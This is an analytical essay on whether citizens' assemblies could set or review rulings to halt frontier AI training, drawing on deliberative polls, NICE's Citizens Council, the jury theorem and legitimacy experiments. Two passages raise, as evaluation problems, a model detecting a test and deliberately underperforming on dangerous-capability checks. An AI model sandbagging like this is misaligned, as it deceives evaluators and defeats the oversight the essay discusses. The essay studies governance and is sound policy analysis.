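On 26 March 2026, 99 representatives of Scottish and British public life met for a day to discuss what the Scottish and UK governments' ambitions for AI would require, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Data and AI Exchange*. They came from government, the health service, finance, universities and civic groups, as well as the wider public. The organisers called the meeting a stakeholder assembly, and it was not a citizens' assembly. Its main recommendation to the UK government was a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society,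 according to the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Participants also wanted steady investment in AI skills, longer-term planning of computing infrastructure, and a legal test of public benefit before companies can use Scottish health data. The recommendation for a permanent assembly would matter to a halt procedure, but it came from people who mostly deal with AI policy professionally, so it is not evidence of what randomly chosen citizens would want.

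The closest exercise in the United States, where most frontier training takes place, was a deliberative poll that Stanford University held in October 2025 with 202 people from across the country and another 52 from Colorado. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* says they discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make or guide decisions about people, which does not cover generative AI. The organisers compared the participants with control groups, which those in South Korea and Taiwan do not seem to have done.

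### Consultations run by AI companies

Companies have also consulted the public about their own products, on terms the companies set. Meta has run Community Forums with Stanford since 2022, at first on the metaverse, its project for shared virtual worlds. It later held one on AI with people from the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain. Max Chen of Meta described the results at the April 2024 meeting with Taiwan's ministry. Participants were excited about AI but worried about misinformation, human rights and privacy, and they wanted labels, cited sources and control over their data. Meta replied that labelling was important and that it was already working on an industry standard, so the forum did not test whether the company would follow an answer it disliked.

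In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that experiments with public input into technology, asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans what principles AI should follow. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, Anthropic then trained a model on a constitution based on their answers. The public had more direct influence than in most government consultations, because their words became part of the training. But Anthropic could decide whether to use any of the principles in the models it sold, and people were asked on the assumption that it would keep building models.

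A project with OpenAI the same year was more relevant to halt triggers. It asked which risks of large language models the American public most wanted to measure and reduce, and produced a ranked list meant to inform model tests and release criteria. Evaluators can use a ranking to decide what to test for first, but it doesn't define how bad a result must be before training stops. People who all ranked biological weapons first could still disagree about whether the chance of an attack becomes too high at one in a thousand or one in ten.

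The Collective Intelligence Project lists "what constitutes appropriate risk" among the decisions that a few people now make for everyone. Yet none of its five projects in 2023 put that question to the public. A company that asked it might get an answer that meant stopping work. The company would not have to comply, but it would have to explain publicly why it was taking more risk than the citizens it had consulted would accept. AI companies would therefore have a strong reason to choose easier questions, which is a weakness in Landemore's idea that they could run a global deliberation.

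### The missing question about halts

The closest thing to a vote on a halt comes from the Taiwan poll, where members considered whether the government should make companies suspend an AI system that had violated information integrity standards until it had been reviewed and corrected. Support fell from 90.4% before the discussion to 83.5% after it. The proposal roughly resembles a halt ruling, since someone finds a violation and the system stops until it has been reviewed. But it applies to systems already in use, and to misinformation rather than catastrophe. Members were not asked who should decide that a violation had occurred, or how certain that decision should be.

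Among members, 79.4% agreed that an independent and representative group of citizens should oversee fact-checking, which is normally a job for specialists. One of the main concerns in the discussions was whether citizens should help make AI policy instead of leaving it to experts and scholars.

Experts have begun to estimate the probabilities that citizens would have to judge. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of more than 200 specialists, who put the chance of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For several of the risks, they thought the chance would still be at least 10% after practical precautions. The study describes this as unacceptable under most systems of risk governance, but a citizens' panel could judge that for itself.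 Members might accept a 10% chance of losing $100 billion in return for large benefits but refuse the same chance of a million deaths.

*Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the acceptable level of existential risk a "long-avoided question". It argues that people become too tired of distant threats to think about them, and suggests deliberative polls as a remedy. This proposal and Xiyue's case for letting assemblies decide how much risk to bear are both plausible, but nobody seems to have tested either on the risk from frontier AI.

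One small study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), did ask lay people about extinction. It surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event where Soares, who believes advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes and Kestin then put counterarguments to him for 35. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similarly permanent rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

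These people chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they were nothing like a random sample. They also estimated how likely a disaster was, not what likelihood would justify halting training. But most members of a citizens' assembly would be newcomers too, and the result suggests that a single speaker can shift newcomers' views quite far in an hour. The Swiss members, by contrast, came to view AI more favourably after hearing mostly from the university's AI centre. The two groups differed in many other ways, but whoever picked the witnesses for a panel on halts would probably have considerable influence over its answer.

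### What the polls of 2026 add

Pollsters have asked Americans about the pace of AI much more directly than any panel has. Majorities in all five polls that Hendrix collected objected to the pace, but the share who wanted to stop varied widely between polls. When Quinnipiac University offered the options of stopping or slowing the development of powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated", 30% chose to stop and 47% to slow down. A week earlier, CBS News and YouGov had offered the same two options without that condition, and only 12% chose to stop and 43% to slow down. Differences in samples and methods may explain some of the gap, but people probably find a stop more reasonable when it has a purpose and an end, as a halt ruling would.

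The public is also less united than the totals suggest. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats but only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. In three other polls with results by party, 54% to 59% of Republicans thought AI was moving too quickly. Some Republicans evidently dislike the pace but do not want companies to change it, perhaps because they worry about China. Panel members would have to confront that conflict, which poll respondents can avoid when answering a single question.

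The panels reveal little about how Americans would resolve it. The Swiss members came closest to discussing pace when they wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". They called for politicians to act faster, not for developers to slow down.

Taiwan's results at least show how far opinions can move in an afternoon. If American support for slowing or stopping fell as much as Taiwanese support for suspending AI systems did, it would drop from 77% to 70% in the Quinnipiac poll and from 55% to 48%, short of a majority, in the CBS poll. If it fell as much as Taiwanese support for disclosing algorithms did, neither poll would show a majority. Support could also rise, as concern did at Harvard.

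## Whether lay panels can judge expert findings

People whose opinions change a lot in an afternoon may have understood the evidence, or they may have followed whoever explained it to them. It would be especially hard to tell which had happened with a halt ruling. Suppose evaluators report that a model broke into 12 of 40 test networks. The developer replies that nobody was defending those networks, and a dissenting scientist suspects that the model detected the test and deliberately underperformed. To judge whether the model had reached the trigger for a halt, members would need to know how realistic the networks were and how deliberate underperformance is detected. Most members would never see the logs that might settle the dispute, because the logs would also show how to carry out the attacks. A few weekends of briefing cannot replace years of training or make up for the missing evidence.

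Defenders of lay panels reply that members could hear specialists who disagreed, judge whose reasons survived questioning, and decide how much risk was acceptable, all without repeating the tests, much as the Cambridge residents did in their hearings on DNA research. Schuttevaar (2019), in *Can Mini-Publics Make Wise Decisions?*, supports this with the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that even biased people can reason well when they have to assess other people's arguments. Culyer (2009), a health economist, describes a similar division of work, in which interested groups supply the values and criteria, experts draw up the options, and randomly selected citizens evaluate them. A British committee on radioactive waste seems to have used this model successfully, though Culyer judges its success by the fact that the government liked the report.

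The reply works better for acceptable risk than for the factual finding. Schuttevaar quotes the philosopher David Estlund's challenge to rule by experts: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The challenge is a good one when a scientist wants to decide how many deaths society should risk, but it is weaker when the question is whether a model has reached the trigger, because what matters there is being correct.

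### The jury theorem

There is a mathematical argument that a crowd of mediocre judges can still be correct. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published it in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and that each member of a panel has the same probability *p* of choosing the right one. Suppose also that the members' errors are independent, so that one member's mistake gives no clue about whether another will make it. The chance that a majority of 101 members is right is then

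Σ C(101, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 51 to *k* = 101,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* members out of 101. If each member is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and the panel does far worse than a coin toss.

| Members | Each right 55% of the time, independently | Each right 45% of the time, independently | Right 55% of the time on average, after one shared briefing |
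|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 63% | 37% | 65% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 75% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 75% |

The last column shows what happens when members' errors are not independent. It assumes that the organisers' briefing is sound three times out of four, and that each member then has a 65% chance of being right. When the briefing is misleading, that chance falls to 25%. Members are still right 55% of the time on average, but now they tend to be wrong together. A panel of 101 is almost always right after a sound briefing and wrong after a misleading one, so it is right about 75% of the time. Adding 900 members makes no difference, because they all read the same briefing.

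Discussion can have a similar effect. If 96 members went along with the majority of five confident colleagues, each right 55% of the time, the panel would be right about 59% of the time, whatever its size. Schuttevaar recommends that members vote before they deliberate and speak in random order. This would record what they thought before they influenced each other, but could not correct a mistake they had all taken from the same expert.

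Nine experts who were each right 80% of the time would reach the right majority verdict about 98% of the time if their errors were independent. But if they all relied on one flawed test, they would probably all be wrong. A lay panel could help by giving a dissenting scientist a chance to expose such a flaw in public. Letting the panel decide the factual question afresh would be riskier. If the experts were right 90% of the time and the citizens 84%, giving the citizens the final vote would make the outcome less reliable.

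Nobody knows whether lay members would be right more than half the time about a frontier model. For example, they might take a model's failure on a test of dangerous capabilities as proof that it was safe, when it could have failed on purpose. Condorcet's jury theorem also doesn't apply to how much risk is acceptable, because that question has no correct answer for a majority to find.

### What members learn

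Studies of deliberative polls have found that participants know measurably more afterwards, and that average opinions often change substantially. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) brought together four large American polls from 2019 to 2023, in which nearly 2,500 people considered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. After deliberating, Democrats and Republicans were on average 0.31 points closer on a scale from 0 to 10. The overall standard deviation of opinions also fell by about 0.13.

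The same researchers then had 4,088 Americans talk to AI chatbots for an average of ten minutes, most of them about a topic from the polls. People's views tended to move in the same directions as in the polls, but the gap between the parties did not narrow. A control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern. Perhaps much of the change in a deliberative poll comes from information, which a chatbot can also supply, while the parties move closer because their supporters meet each other.

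None of this shows that the participants' new opinions were more accurate. Hewitt and colleagues use deliberative polls as a standard because they consider the process fair, and most of the proposals had no correct answer to check against. Opinions also converge when everyone has absorbed the same mistake. Reviewing a halt ruling would depend most on noticing what the writers of a briefing left out, and a member may learn a great deal from the briefing without noticing this.

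Breckon, Hopkins and Rickey (2019) are more confident in *Evidence vs Democracy*. They studied eight mini-publics and similar forums, mostly in Europe, and concluded that participants in every case understood the research and made wise decisions. They report no independent test of whether the decisions were wise, and their examples show how hard the work was. At a French conference on teaching arithmetic, one jury member had to underline and reread the evidence document and ask her husband what he thought. That jury consisted of teachers, parents and others with an interest in schools, so a random sample of the public might have struggled more. Members of an English jury on the health service complained that two days were too short for all the information they received.

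Schuttevaar doubts that such cases can prove much, because organisers choose which questions to give to mini-publics and successful ones are more likely to be written up. Schuttevaar considers a decision wise if the relevant experts could endorse it. This standard is awkward for reviewing a halt, because a panel that corrected a real mistake might fail until the experts changed their minds, while one that always agreed with them would pass easily but add little.

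### Who supplies the evidence

If members depend on what they hear, whoever picks the witnesses has much of the power, as the dispute over witnesses in South Australia suggested. At the English jury on the health service, most of the experts who testified had also chosen the topic, and Breckon and colleagues judged them too close to it to be impartial.

Organisers have tried several remedies. DemocracyCo, an Australian company, asks people with opposing interests to nominate speakers, marks each speaker's leanings with a colour, and tells members to "choose a rainbow". At a deliberative poll on Northern Ireland's divided schools, experts could only answer questions, and moderators could cut them off. The question-only format limits a charming speaker's advantage, but it requires members to know what to ask.

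The most relevant example for AI is probably an Australian forum on pandemics, where members considered when the authorities should quarantine people by force. They received two-page summaries based on reviews of the research, along with scenarios built from statistical models. Where scientists disagreed, the organisers explained the disagreement and how strong the evidence was on each side. A committee of academics and officials checked all the material first.

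Breckon and colleagues recommend systematic reviews, which gather all the available studies on a question, because a single expert can pick the studies that suit an argument. A panel on pandemics can draw on research into earlier outbreaks, but a panel on a new AI model might have only one or two sets of tests, all a few weeks old, and no independent literature to compare them with. The AI panel would need a second team to repeat the most important tests, or at least check how the first team ran them.

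### NICE's Citizens Council

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) spent more than a decade trying to keep lay judgements about values separate from expert judgements about evidence. NICE advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments are worth funding. It compares treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), equivalent to one year in full health. A drug that costs £10,000 more than the existing treatment and adds half a QALY costs £20,000 per QALY. Since 2004, NICE has normally treated anything up to £20,000–£30,000 per QALY as good value.

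Researchers can estimate what a drug costs and how much health it produces, but someone has to decide whether a year of life should count for more when, for example, the patient is young or dying. NICE said that its advisers were well qualified to judge the science but had "no special legitimacy" to impose their own values. In 2002 it therefore set up a Citizens Council of 30 people who roughly reflected the population. *NICE proposals for citizens council condemned by patients* (Gulland, 2002) reported that members would receive £150 a day and meet for three days twice a year. Doctors, nurses, lobbyists and representatives of patient groups could not join.

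NICE's citizens' council had no say on individual treatments. Michael Rawlins, NICE's chairman, said that many of these decisions needed scientific judgement, and that NICE could not afford 30 to 40 citizens' councils a year. Rulings to halt AI training would presumably be much rarer, so only his point about scientific judgement would apply to them. The head of the Patients Association said many people might see the council as a "toothless tiger".

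At each meeting, council members heard experts with different views, did exercises and discussed a question from NICE. Their report went out for public comment and then to NICE's board, which decided how to use it. Haslam (2016), who chaired NICE at the time, explained in *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements* that the questions usually came from NICE's own advisory committees when they could not settle a value judgement.

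The council had some influence. Its reports helped NICE write 13 ethical principles in 2005, which the committees were supposed to consult (Charlton, 2019, *NICE and Fair?*). In the council's report on age, 22 members opposed being more generous to some age groups because of their social roles, such as raising children (NICE). NICE's 2008 guidance took the same position.

NICE disagreed with the members on another question. In January 2006 it asked them about the "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person from imminent death whatever the cost. NICE's *Rule of rescue* (2006) records that 21 of the 27 members wanted to apply it in exceptional cases, and that they listed factors for deciding which cases qualified. *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health and health care* (Shah, Cookson and colleagues, 2011) reports that NICE declined to adopt the rule in 2008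 because it also had to consider anonymous patients who had nobody to argue for them. NICE gave a serious reason publicly, which is what an advisory panel can fairly expect.

But NICE changed its policy after patients and politicians protested its rejection of several cancer drugs in 2008. In 2009 it began to allow up to about £50,000 per QALY for some drugs that extend the lives of dying patients. NICE regarded this as separate from the rule of rescue because the new policy favoured a type of patient rather than a particular person. Still, the protests seem to have influenced NICE more in a few months than three days of deliberation had.

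### Value judgements in the technical manual

It was also hard to separate values from science, because some of the value judgements were built into the calculations. NICE used to discount future health benefits by 3.5% a year, so a year of healthy life gained 30 years from now counted for 36% of one gained today. This made a drug for a rare childhood cancer look poor value, since the children it saved would benefit for decades. After public criticism, NICE allowed a rate of 1.5% in such cases, which raises the figure to 64%. It consulted the Citizens Council several months later. The members gave qualified support but were reluctant to list the circumstances that would justify the lower rate.

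Charlton found other examples. NICE leaves a treatment's effect on economic productivity out of its calculations. This choice affects how it values people of working age, but it appears as a technical requirement 45 pages into a 95-page manual. Charlton also describes the origin of the main decision rules, including the £20,000–£30,000 threshold, as unclear. The citizens had advised on the principles, but the threshold, which was the most important number, did not come from them.

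A halt trigger would contain similar choices, such as whether a model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100 attempts counts as having the capability. An assembly might set the acceptable level of harm but never hear about the scoring rule that determines whether its limit has any effect. Someone would have to review the test protocol beforehand and identify the choices citizens should make.

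### The evaluation and the end of the council

The council's evaluators recorded and transcribed its first four meetings (Davies, Wetherell and Barnet 2006, *Citizens at the centre*). NICE changed the format as it went along, partly in response to their findings, and the evaluators saw a "perceptible rise" in deliberation (*Reactions, reflections and reworkings*). By the fourth meeting, NICE had also replaced ten members, chosen by lot, because it worried that members would begin to think like insiders (*Better by design?*). A standing panel on AI would face the same choice between experienced members and fresh ones.

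The evaluation in *Reframing citizen deliberation* was mixed. The members had enjoyed the work and NICE had found uses for their reports, but a reader who wanted to see citizens' values set out and reconciled by reasoning "would emerge disappointed". This is a serious weakness in a body meant to supply reasoned values. An expert committee can do little with a vote of 21 to 6 in a new case unless it knows the majority's reasons. Later reports may have been better. A NICE official praised the 2014 report for describing the members' conclusions in their own words.

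The council met less and less. By 2016 its schedule was down to two days a year, a third of the original plan, but it had already stopped meeting. Its last report, on the use of anonymised care records, is dated November 2015 (NICE), and Charlton found that the council had not met since that year. Several people interviewed for the study suggested that NICE's committees no longer regularly consulted the ethical principles. NICE could apparently stop calling meetings without having to abolish the council. A standing panel on AI would be safer if the law fixed its meetings or let members call their own.

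*Public values and plurality in health priority setting* reports that in December 2020 NICE proposed NICE Listens, a more flexible process to be used only when needed. NICE has also held separate public dialogues. In 2023, 55 people attended five workshops on how NICE should choose its topics (Murray and Shah, 2025, *Focusing On What Matters Most*). The Social Agency ran a later dialogue on how much extra weight NICE should give to severe illness, and said the core challenge was making such a technical subject accessible. That question was about values and involved no secret evidence, and members had four workshops to consider it.

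### Evidence that a panel cannot see

The Citizens Council could largely avoid secrecy because it dealt with general questions. So could citizens who set a halt trigger in advance, but not those who ratified or reviewed a ruling. How much they would miss depends on why the evidence is secret. Commercial information, such as a developer's training methods, loses value with time, and a regulator could show it to members who signed a confidentiality agreement. A leak might cost the company a great deal, but a court could award damages, whereas no court could undo the harm from leaked instructions for making a biological weapon.

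Members could still examine much of the evidence without seeing anything hazardous. They could read the trigger for a halt, the test plan and the scoring rules, and check whether the evaluators had changed the pass mark after seeing the results. They could ask whether a second team had confirmed the finding, who had paid the evaluators and why any scientist dissented. These checks would expose a careless or biased procedure, but they would not show whether the model's plan for a pathogen would work, which in some cases would be the whole dispute.

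One option is to give the members security clearance and show them everything. The government would then decide who could serve, which would give it influence over a panel that is supposed to be independent. Vetting might exclude people with relatives abroad or a criminal record, and a civic lottery could not fully correct for their absence. The members also could not explain their verdict in public, so other citizens would have to trust the panel much as they would otherwise have trusted the experts.

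Smaller panels are also less likely to leak secrets, but under the jury theorem's assumptions, larger ones are more likely to reach a correct verdict. Suppose each cleared member has a 1% chance of leaking something dangerous. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 11 members and about 64% with 101. But if each member independently has a 55% chance of being right, cutting the panel from 101 to 11 lowers the chance of a correct verdict from 84% to 63%.

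The other option is to publish a summary with the dangerous details removed. This is cheaper, and anyone can read it, including the press. But whoever writes the summary has even more influence than whoever picks the witnesses, because nobody on the panel can check what is missing. The developer would be a poor choice to write it, and the expert body would be summarising the case for its own ruling.

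A compromise would be to let a few cleared specialists see the full results, some nominated by the developer and others by its critics. They would have to agree that the summary was fair, or explain where they disagreed without revealing hazardous details, and then answer the panel's questions. British courts do something similar in some national security cases, where a cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for a person who is not allowed to see it. If the specialists agreed that the summary was fair, panel members would have fairly good reason to trust it. But if the specialists disagreed about the hazardous details, members would have to choose between them without seeing those details.

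## Whether lay review makes decisions more legitimate

Citizens who cannot see the decisive evidence are unlikely to make a halt ruling more accurate. They might still make it more legitimate, either because the public accepts it more readily or because they have a better claim than the experts to decide part of it. Researchers have tested the effect on public acceptance in several survey experiments, and philosophers disagree about whether citizens have the better claim.

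### People who lose the decision

People who like a decision usually accept it however it was reached, so the useful test is how people who dislike it react. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week. Each person then read an invented account of the decision, which always went against them. In some accounts parliament decided, and in others voters decided in a referendum. A third of the participants read about a decision made without a citizens' assembly. Another third read that an assembly had recommended what they wanted, but parliament or the voters had overruled it. The rest read that an assembly had recommended the outcome they opposed, and parliament or the voters had agreed.

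Participants then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result. The table shows their average willingness to accept it, on a scale from 0 to 10, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| Final decision by | No assembly | Assembly overruled | Assembly followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Referendum | 6.8 | 7.0 | 7.1 |

Across parliamentary votes and referendums, an assembly raised acceptance by 0.58 points and perceived fairness by 0.96 when the final decision matched its advice. When the decision went against its advice, the assembly still raised perceived fairness by 0.45 but had no detectable effect on acceptance. Holding a referendum mattered more than holding an assembly. People who lost a referendum held without an assembly were more willing to accept the result than people who lost a parliamentary vote that an assembly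 had supported. The United States has no national referendums, so it could not use the more effective method to decide on a halt.

The assembly produced gains among people who did not trust politicians much and made no difference among the others. This is partly encouraging, since distrustful people are the hardest for any authority to win over. But people who already trusted the government to halt AI training would probably not think better of the halt if citizens reviewed it.

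### When the government ignores the panel

Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, found that consulting citizens can also do harm. They showed 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, mock newspaper articles about how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 randomly selected citizens recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without consulting citizens. Participants gave ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

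When the government adopted both recommendations, perceived fairness was 0.64 points higher than when it decided after only internal discussion, and acceptance was 0.45 points higher. When it adopted neither, fairness was 0.64 points lower, acceptance was 0.53 points lower, and trust in the government fell by about a quarter of a point. Adopting only one seemed to leave people slightly less satisfied than if the government had not consulted citizens.

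These figures give a rough rule for when consulting a panel increases acceptance. If a regulator follows the panel's advice with probability *q* and otherwise rejects it, the expected change in acceptance is 0.45*q* − 0.53(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above 54%. A regulator who expected to overrule the citizens half the time would do better not to convene them. In the Irish experiment, by contrast, rejecting a panel's advice did not reduce acceptance. It isn't clear why the two experiments differ. Irish people have seen governments decline an assembly's advice before, and may resent it less because they half expect it.

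Suppose that experts halt a model's training and a citizens' panel reviews the ruling. If the panel agrees and the halt stands, both experiments suggest that opponents will accept it a little more readily. If the panel wants to lift the halt and the regulator refuses, the Irish experiment suggests that the review does nothing for the decision's legitimacy, and the Flemish experiment suggests that it does harm. If the regulator gives way and training resumes, the experiments suggest that people who feared the model would accept this slightly better than if the regulator had lifted the halt without a panel. But nobody in either experiment lost to a panel that had contradicted scientists about a danger. A gain of half a point on welfare or transport might easily disappear when people believe that their lives are at stake.

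### Which panels people accept

According to Van Dijk, Pow and Marien's *How minipublics can help democracy*, outsiders who see a panel's members as "people like them" are more supportive of the panel and its recommendations.

In late 2022, a second Irish experiment tested this with 1,308 people and the same basic-income proposal. In every scenario, parliament decided against the participant's view, and the assembly, if there was one, agreed with parliament. An assembly that closely mirrored the population raised perceived fairness and acceptance of the decision by about 60% of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect for a paragraph of text. The gain fell by roughly half when people who disagreed with the participant were over-represented by five percentage points, and it disappeared at 20 points. Over-representing university graduates also reduced the gain, but by less.

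A purely random draw will often fail this test. If the public is evenly divided and organisers draw 100 members this way, one side will be over-represented by at least five points about 37% of the time. Organisers can prevent this by matching the panel to the public's initial opinions, as South Korea's committee did. For a panel on AI, they would need a good survey of public opinion on halts before drawing names.

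Most people never learn about such imbalances, and real ones may affect acceptance less than invented ones. During Luxembourg's climate assembly of 2022, researchers gave people true information about its members, such as the share with a master's degree. On average, this hardly changed people's willingness to accept the assembly's proposals, though those who had been sceptical of the assembly became more accepting when they learned that it represented a group fairly. A halt would be different because a company losing millions of dollars a day would have a strong reason to publicise any fault in the panel's make-up.

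The evidence on how to increase public trust in citizens' panels is mixed. *Do voters trust deliberative minipublics?* reports experiments on real panels in three American states, where respondents were on average unsure about the panels or leaned towards distrust. Explaining how the panels worked did not increase trust, and one result suggests that hearing about balanced testimony from both sides reduced it, perhaps by reminding respondents of ordinary party politics. In Finland, details about how a citizens' jury on climate policy had worked also made no difference, but people trusted the jury more after reading its recommendations and reasons. A panel reviewing a halt should therefore put most of its effort into explaining its verdict, which would be difficult if the evidence were secret.

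Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, ran identical experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland to test how much power people would give a panel. Respondents rated imaginary panels that differed in several features at once, and the ratings were used to estimate how much each feature mattered. The results were almost the same in all three countries. People liked the idea of panels but were reluctant to let them make binding decisions. They preferred large panels and clear majorities, and most wanted panels to supplement elected institutions rather than replace them. Respondents who had taken part in a panel were more open to giving panels power, but fewer than 5% had.

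The preference for clear majorities makes statistical sense. If an informed public were evenly split over lifting a halt, a random panel of 150 would produce a bare majority for lifting it about 47% of the time, but a majority of 60% or more less than 1% of the time. Requiring 60% of citizens' votes to overturn an expert finding would therefore make it very unlikely that chance in selecting the panel decided the outcome. It would also favour the experts, which seems reasonable for a finding of fact but harder to justify for a judgement about acceptable risk.

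People want panels to advise rather than decide, yet in Flanders they objected when the government treated a panel's advice as not binding. A regulator could perhaps avoid some of the damage by saying in advance what it would do with each possible verdict, though none of these experiments tested that.

### The lockdown experiment

Basic income and transport are ordinary political questions, whereas a halt ruling would be an emergency decision. The nearest test comes from April 2020, early in the Covid pandemic. Muradova and Suiter (2022), in *Public compliance with difficult political decisions in times of a pandemic*, showed 2,088 people in the United States and Britain a realistic news item in which the government extended the lockdown by a month. In one version, a citizens' assembly of 1,000 randomly chosen people had recommended the extension after five days online with doctors and economists.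 The other versions attributed the recommendation to a committee of politicians, said the decision followed an open public consultation, or gave no background.

The assembly did not make people more willing to comply, and neither did the committee or the consultation. One reason may be that willingness had little room to rise, since it already averaged 9 out of 10 among British participants and 8.4 among Americans. The assembly also made some people less willing. Among those with the least trust in citizens' assemblies, predicted willingness was 7.1 after reading about the assembly, compared with 7.9 in the version with no background. Among those with the most trust, it rose by only a quarter of a point.

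Muradova and Suiter suspected that a government that stops to consult an assembly in a crisis might seem to be admitting that the crisis is not very serious. Their results do not establish this, but the worry applies to halts too. If scientists announced that a model was dangerous and the government then gave 150 people two months to deliberate, the public might reasonably question how serious the danger was. If an assembly had set limits beforehand, as Xiyue proposes, officials could act at once and avoid sending that signal.

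The comparison with lockdowns is limited because a lockdown works only if millions of people obey it, while only developers have to comply with a halt to AI training. Public acceptance therefore matters mainly because it affects whether politicians will uphold the halt.

### Citizens compared with experts

None of these experiments compared a citizens' panel with an expert body. The Flemish panel did better than a government that had consulted nobody outside it, which is a fairly low standard. A citizens' panel on halts would join or contradict experts whom the public already trusts. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports American polling in which 71% trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. Adding citizens to a process run by independent experts might therefore increase legitimacy less than adding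 them to one run by politicians.

The kind of expert probably also matters. In two Finnish experiments in early 2025, with 2,546 participants, people often saw proposals as more legitimate when university researchers were involved. Proposals involving think tanks seemed little more legitimate than those from the government alone. The public might not fully extend its trust in "independent experts" to evaluators who depend on an AI company for access, so a citizens' panel could be more useful in those cases.

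All of these results come from people who read a short text and answered questions straight away. In the first Irish experiment, only about 40% of participants could recall exactly what the decision was and how it had been made, although the results were similar among those who could. In a real halt, people would hear about the ruling for weeks from companies, party leaders and worried scientists, and many would never hear about the panel, just as many Irish voters had not heard of their abortion assembly. In the experiments by Goldberg and colleagues, only 13% of American respondents said they knew about such panels. A real panel might therefore have a smaller effect than an invented one, or a larger one if a popular politician championed or attacked it.

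### Deferring to strangers

Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019) that a panel could be well liked and still have no right to decide. In Lafont's view, people govern themselves only if they can see the laws they must obey as justified to them, and so as in some sense their own. Panel members study and argue, and many change their minds, as intended, so by the end they no longer think like the public they came from. Everyone else has to obey their decision without knowing whether the members share their values, and without being able to remove them. Lafont calls this blind deference. Deferring to a party is different, because people choose a party whose values they broadly know.

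Lafont still sees a use for panels that only advise. They could show the public where an informed group disagrees with the majority, or warn that politicians are ignoring a popular view. Other citizens could then weigh the panel's reasons. *Catching the deliberative wave* reports a German experiment with 2,039 people, designed partly to test Lafont's objection, in which respondents also preferred recommendations that did not bind the government.

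Landemore, whose proposals for AI appeared earlier, takes the opposite view. In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore proposes giving at least part of parliament's role to citizens chosen by lot, arguing that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of power while elections favour people with money, confidence and connections. Landemore also reports that 65% of the members of France's climate convention said they were not speaking only for themselves. This partly answers the complaint that members chosen by lot represent nobody, but feeling responsible for others does not give those others a say.

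Each person's equal chance of being selected is also very small. If the United States drew a new panel of 100 every year from its roughly 270 million adults, someone eligible for 60 years would have about a one in 45,000 chance of ever serving.

Other defenders of binding panels reply to Lafont more directly. They say that studying a subject does not turn ordinary people into an elite, since anyone can do it, and that members soon go home and live under the rules they made. They also argue that people can be held accountable by having to explain their decisions, as well as by the threat of removal. Ancient Athens chose many officials by lot and made them account for their conduct when their terms ended. Finally, these defenders accuse Lafont of a double standard for accepting that courts may strike down laws, although voters usually cannot remove the judges. Lafont answers that courts let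 any citizen demand that the majority justify a law publicly.

If citizens did not review a halt ruling, the public would be deferring to a panel of scientists, whom it also did not choose and cannot remove. This deference need not be blind on factual findings, because people can look at the scientists' qualifications, their past mistakes and whether other experts agree. That information does not help them decide how much risk to accept, and on that question the scientists' values may be further from the public's than those of a random sample of citizens. Lafont's objection therefore applies to scientists setting the trigger for a halt at least as strongly as to citizens setting it.

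The objection is more damaging to binding review of individual rulings than to panels that set triggers for a halt. Lafont wants panels to persuade other people with reasons, and the defenders want panels to explain their decisions. Both require panels to make their evidence and reasoning public. A panel that set a trigger could publish everything it had heard and let people debate it for months. But if a panel lifted a halt because of secret evidence, it couldn't publish that evidence, and everyone would bear a risk while having to trust strangers who had overruled the scientists.

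A review panel could still meet part of Lafont's standard for courts. The law could let any citizen or developer petition the panel, and could require the panel to publish its reasons with only the hazardous details removed. It might then be acceptable for the panel to ask the experts to reconsider a ruling, but a power to cancel the ruling would need a stronger justification.

### The case for elected bodies

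Some philosophers would go further than binding panels and replace elections with lotteries. Alexander Guerrero, the best-known advocate of this idea, calls it lottocracy and proposes a separate legislature for each subject, made up of randomly chosen citizens who learn from experts. Guerrero argues that most voters know too little to hold politicians to account, so powerful industries capture the politicians. This is a serious worry about AI, where a few very rich companies have strong views about regulation.

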